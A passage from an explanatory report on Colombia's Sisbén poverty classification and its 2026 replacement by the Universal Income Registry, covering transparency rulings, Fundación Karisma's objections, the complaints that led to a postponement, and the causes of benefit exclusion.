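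Privacy International lists as an "achieved result" that De Schutter urged the government not to let the classification lead to automatic or immediate exclusion, particularly of vulnerable people. His written request was narrower. He asked that informal workers, who make up more than half of Colombia's workforce, not lose support immediately and automatically when they move into formal jobs.

In *Visit to Colombia*, the final report to the UN Human Rights Council, De Schutter (2025) explains that the threat of losing support discourages people from taking formal work. Facebook users had expressed the same fear, that a couple of months in a formal job could affect their benefits for much longer. In the passages on Sisbén, De Schutter encourages the government to replace the system with the RUI but does not take up the demand for an independent audit. The submission may have helped draw attention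 to Sisbén, but De Schutter also met eight ministries and many other groups, so the overlap does not show how much influence the submission had.

### A ruling about another system

A possible route to more openness came from a case about CoronApp, the government's pandemic app, rather than Sisbén. In ruling T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court considered access to information about the app and also ordered the state to act on algorithmic transparency, meaning public access to how an automated system works and an explanation for the people it affects. The government then drafted a directive for public bodies. In its *Comentarios* of August 2025, Fundación Karisma described the draft as a response to the Court's order and called it complete overall, but raised seven objections. Botero had stepped down as director by then, and the document names no individual author.

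In the passage of the ruling that Karisma quotes, the judges distinguish two kinds of transparency. With "perfect" transparency, a person knows all of a system's rules and how its makers created it. With "meaningful" transparency, a person knows enough to understand and assess the system behind a public decision. The judges wrote that people do not necessarily need all the information. The second standard could allow the DNP to keep Sisbén's exact weights secret while explaining its methods, error rates and individual results.

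Karisma's main concern was that the directive would have little force. The draft included no way to hold agencies responsible for ignoring it, and it said that they "may" adopt safeguards such as impact assessments, which Karisma wanted to be mandatory. Karisma also objected that the draft made copyright its first guiding principle, since copyright had been the reason given for refusing information in the CoronApp case. Removing that principle would not make Sisbén's formula public, because the DNP cites macroeconomic stability as its reason for keeping the formula secret. Karisma's request for strict limits on all exceptions to disclosure is more relevant to Sisbén.

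The draft also gave only the citizens affected by a system the right to an explanation of it. Karisma wanted journalists and citizen oversight groups to have the same right. A family could ask why it was in group C, but a journalist could not use that right to ask how the formula treats families across the country who have a disabled child.

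## 2026: the Universal Income Registry replaces Sisbén's classification

While Karisma was asking for explanations of Sisbén's results, the government was already building a system to take over the classification. Congress created the Universal Income Registry (RUI) in article 70 of Law 2294 of 2023, President Gustavo Petro's national development plan. The article puts the DNP in charge of the RUI and makes it the only instrument for targeting social programmes. *Decreto 875 de 2024* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2024), issued on 8 July 2024, sets out the transition.

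The previous government, under Iván Duque, created the Social Household Register in 2020, and the officials who designed it had already raised the need for information on the whole population, including people with the highest incomes. The RUI uses that register as its main source of data and is meant to classify everyone in Colombia who has a valid identity document, whereas Sisbén covers only people who have been surveyed. This takes the country closer to the single profile that López warned of in 2020.

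### Recorded, estimated and declared income

According to García Blandón, the RUI uses three kinds of information: income that the state can observe through tax and social security payments, administrative records of a household's social and economic characteristics, and what people declare about themselves. In a 2024 slide presentation, the DNP called this a "hybrid model" and named the quality of the sources as one of the challenges.

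People must make a declaration when the records about them are incomplete or out of date, and must repeat it at least once a year. One adult describes the home, family ties, health and schooling for the whole household, under oath. Each household member over 18 declares their own work, income and spending. The DNP then checks the declarations against the records.

The Sisbén survey continues for now. In June 2026, after rumours that Sisbén would end on 1 July, the DNP explained that it would remain a source of information within the new model, according to *¿Se acaba el Sisbén?* (2026), an article in the Cali newspaper El País. Under the decree, the municipal Sisbén offices are to become information offices, which collect declarations and send local records to the DNP.

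| | Sisbén IV | RUI |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Households that surveyors visit in poor areas or that ask for a survey | Everyone in Colombia with a valid identity document |
| Main source | Survey answers, which the DNP checks against other records | Public and private records, including Sisbén data, with declarations to fill the gaps |
| Income | The formula predicts it from the household's traits | Recorded where possible, otherwise estimated |
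| Who declares earnings | One person for the whole household | Each adult individually |
| Updates | Mainly a new survey, on request | New data in the records, and yearly declarations where records are incomplete |
| Where to correct an error | Municipal Sisbén office | The body that keeps the faulty record |
| Result | Groups A to D | Groups A to D |

Recorded income can correct some of the errors in a proxy means test. The invented Díaz family, which lives in a poor house but earns well, would no longer look poor if its earnings appeared in tax records. The invented Rojas family has a brick house but has lost most of its earnings. It might benefit because social security contributions stop when a formal job ends, and the DNP could see this without a new survey.

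These gains depend on the work being formal, and more than half of Colombia's workers are informal. In an invented example, two families of four each earn 2 million pesos a month, or 500,000 per person. In the first, one adult earns 1.6 million in a registered job and the other earns 400,000 selling food in the street. In the second, all the income is informal. If the RUI used recorded income where it existed and an estimate elsewhere, it would credit the first family with at least 400,000 pesos per person. It would estimate the second family's income from its house, schooling and other traits, and the result might be 280,000 per person. With a cutoff of 300,000, only the second family would qualify, although both earn the same.

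A missing record is also ambiguous, because a person who pays no social security contributions may be out of work or working informally. The DNP still needs an estimate or a declaration to tell which. For much of the population, the RUI is therefore likely to remain a proxy means test with better data. It could also strengthen the fear De Schutter described of taking a formal job, since formal wages are the income the state can most easily detect.

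### Contesting a result

Suppose social security records still show a job that a woman left months ago. Under Decree 875, she must ask the body that keeps the record to correct it, and that body then sends the correction to the DNP through the official data channels. Correcting the error at its source keeps it from returning with the next exchange of data. But the woman first has to find out which record is wrong, and if the records are right and the estimate is wrong, there is no source record to correct.

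Karisma had seen both problems in the draft decree. It sent the DNP its comments on 12 January 2024, six months before the final decree (Fundación Karisma, 2024). It called the change of system an exceptionally good opportunity to correct policies that might have excluded people unfairly. The table compares its requests with the relevant provisions of the decree.

| Karisma's objection | What it asked for | What the decree provides |
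|---|---|---|
| People cannot correct a record they cannot identify | The DNP should name the record and explain the classification | The correction clause sends people to the source agency and gives the DNP no such duty |
| There is no procedure for mismatches between records | Clear steps and deadlines, with no loss of classification or benefits because of a mismatch | The correction clause sets no deadline |
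| The burden of proof may fall on poor people | The state should presume good faith and prove any error | People declare under oath, and the DNP checks their answers against records |
| Estimates of income can be wrong | Declared income should always take priority, and people should be able to dispute an estimate | People declare only what the records lack |
| Outsiders cannot check the algorithm | Technical oversight by citizens, and appeals against a classification | The DNP designs, runs and adopts the methods |
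| Local offices may not be able to explain results | A duty to tell people how officials processed their data and reached the result | The listed duties of local offices include collecting declarations and producing statistics, but not explaining results |
| Companies could profit from poor people's data | A ban on third-party access and on data exchanges for private benefit, and a public list of the databases used | Private organisations' databases count as possible sources, and local offices must protect confidentiality |
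| People in poverty have no part in the design | Pilot tests in which they take part | Pilots in 2024 and 2025, with no stated role for citizens |

Granting some of these requests would take few resources and carry almost no risk of fraud. The DNP could tell a family that a tax record from a certain year moved it from group B to group C without revealing any weight in the model. Without that information, the right to correct a record is hard to use. Sisbén at least had a written procedure for mismatches, in Decree 441 of 2017. Karisma found no equivalent in article 70, in the decree on the Social Household Register or in that register's operating manual.

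The request that declared income always take priority is much harder to accept, because it would give the most weight to the answer people have the strongest reason to understate. Bottia and colleagues found signs of false answers in Bogotá under an early version of Sisbén. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. A declaration would stand unless a reliable, recent record contradicted it, and the person could dispute that record before losing anything.

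Fundación Karisma supported its case with examples from the Netherlands and Serbia. SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system, profiled people from public data. In Serbia, according to an Amnesty International report that Karisma cites, automating social benefits led to large-scale exclusion. Serbia is the closer comparison because the RUI is meant to determine eligibility, while SyRI looked for signs of fraud. Neither example shows how often the RUI will make mistakes, but both are reasons to check the model before people's benefits depend on it.

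### The start in July and the postponement

The decree planned three phases. In the first, the DNP would define the data sources and the rules for declarations by the end of 2025. In the second, over the same period, it would develop the income model and run pilots. In the third, ending in the first half of 2026, each programme would adjust its criteria and prepare to move its recipients to the new classification.

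Petro's government started the RUI on 1 July 2026, in its last weeks in office. The date fits the decree's schedule. Each programme had to decide what the new groups meant for its cutoff. A cutoff set for Sisbén IV could admit different people under the RUI, even though the group letters were the same.

People could look up their result and download a certificate on an official website, the Ventanilla Social ("social window"). In late August, El País' *Así puede consultar su clasificación en el RUI y descargar el certificado* (2026) warned that the new classification might differ from the one in Sisbén. On 7 September, Pulzo's *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (2026) reported that the government had received more than 112,000 complaints about classification errors and had decided to keep Sisbén in force until July 2027 while it adjusted the RUI. Petro's successor had taken office a month earlier,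 so the new government most likely made this decision.

Enough people disputed their results for the government to slow down a reform already under way, but the number of complaints doesn't measure how often the RUI misclassified people. Some complaints may come from people whom the RUI classified correctly but who stood to lose a benefit. People whose group improved had no reason to complain, and others may not have known that their group had changed.

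Meanwhile, the move to the RUI continued. On 6 October, the El Espectador article *Sisbén* (Ojeda, 2026) discussed 31 October as a date households might need to prepare for. That date cannot have been the end of Sisbén, because the government had by then extended the transition well into 2027.

The extended transition, during which the government is to review technical problems and deal with complaints, runs until 31 July 2027. According to Amnesty International's *Colombia: Calculated exclusion* (2026), the government plans to start gradually replacing Sisbén on 31 December 2027. The Spanish edition gives the same start date.

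Both dates can be right if the government finishes adjusting the RUI and then begins the replacement five months later. The government may also have changed its timetable again between September and December. Amnesty's account is more recent, so the current plan is probably to keep Sisbén in use through the end of 2027 and then replace it with the RUI in stages.

### Antioquia

In the department of Antioquia, whose capital is Medellín, more than 119,000 households had a new classification by September, according to Yepes Vidal (2026), in *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén*. Luis Fernando Agudelo Henao, who heads the department's planning office, explained the changes to the newspaper El Colombiano after thousands of households had become worried about them.

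The reported movement was upwards, out of the extreme poverty group. The 119,000 may also include households that moved in other directions, so the number that left extreme poverty may be smaller. Leaving that group does not mean that a family's life improved. Its income may have risen since its last Sisbén survey, but the RUI may instead have included income that Sisbén missed, or the new model may have overestimated what the family earns.

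The consequences depend on each programme's cutoff. A family that moves from A5 to B1 still counts as poor and keeps its place in a programme that accepts both groups, but would lose its place in one that accepts only group A. Because Sisbén remains in force during the extended transition, a new RUI group may not have changed a family's payments yet.

Antioquia alone had more reclassified households than there were complaints nationwide in early September. Many changes therefore drew no complaint, including any mistakes that families did not notice or did not know how to report. A better test would be to visit a random sample of the reclassified households, measure their income carefully and compare it with both classifications. The extended transition gives the DNP time to do this before the RUI is used to decide who gets help.

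### Nequi and Daviplata

Many Colombians receive wages, family transfers and state benefits through two payment apps, Nequi and Daviplata. After the RUI started, people asked whether having an account could raise their classification and cost them a subsidy. On 9 August, Noticias RCN reported in *¿Tener Nequi o Daviplata sube el puntaje del RUI?* (2026), citing official DNP information, that having an account is not in itself a criterion. The RUI uses household income data from sources such as the tax authority (DIAN) and the PILA, the form employers and workers use to pay social security contributions.

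The answer is reassuring about owning an account but less clear about the money that passes through it. Noticias RCN adds that income can affect the classification when it appears consistently in administrative databases, and that the DNP may use databases beyond those it names. A street seller who takes payments by phone might reasonably wonder whether they count as income. Part of that money pays for stock, so it is not all profit, and a transfer from a relative may be a loan. In 2024 Karisma requested a public list of the databases the DNP consults, which would answer much of this question.

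### Amnesty International and the causes of exclusion

Amnesty published its report on 3 December 2026, while Sisbén was still in use. The report examines why two cash benefits, Colombia Mayor for older people and Renta Ciudadana for poor families, fail to reach many people who could receive them. The headline on Rodríguez Rincón's article in El Espectador blames failures in Sisbén for the exclusion of "millions" of poor Colombians. Amnesty's press release, which Tolerance.ca reposted as *Colombie. Le ciblage automatisé et les lacunes du système de protection sociale* (2026), makes the broader claim that the social protection system as a whole abandons millions of people in poverty. It blames automated systems such as Sisbén in combination with other structural problems.

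The difference matters because a better formula can only fix exclusion caused by the formula. Under Decree 875, each programme sets its conditions according to its aims and budget, so a person can be classified correctly and still receive nothing.

The causes are easier to separate with a hypothetical benefit that is meant for 1,000 poor older people in a city but has money for only 500.

| Reason for exclusion (invented figures) | People excluded |
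|---|---|
| The database has no record of them | 80 |
| The classification puts them above the cutoff | 170 |
| They fail another programme rule, such as a residence requirement | 50 |
| They qualify, but the money has run out | 200 |
| Total | 500 |

If the DNP corrected all 170 classification errors and those people met the other rules, 870 people would qualify instead of 700. The programme would still pay 500 and exclude 500. The correction would be fairer, because the 170 would have a chance of a place, but it would not reduce the number of poor people without the benefit. Reducing that number would require more money, unless some places had gone to people who were not poor and a better classification could free those places for poor people.

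The RUI could reduce the first kind of exclusion by covering the whole population, and the second if it has good income records. But it cannot fund benefits for the 200 people who already qualify. If its new classifications move families above a programme's cutoff while the budget stays the same, the waiting list may shrink only because fewer people count as eligible.
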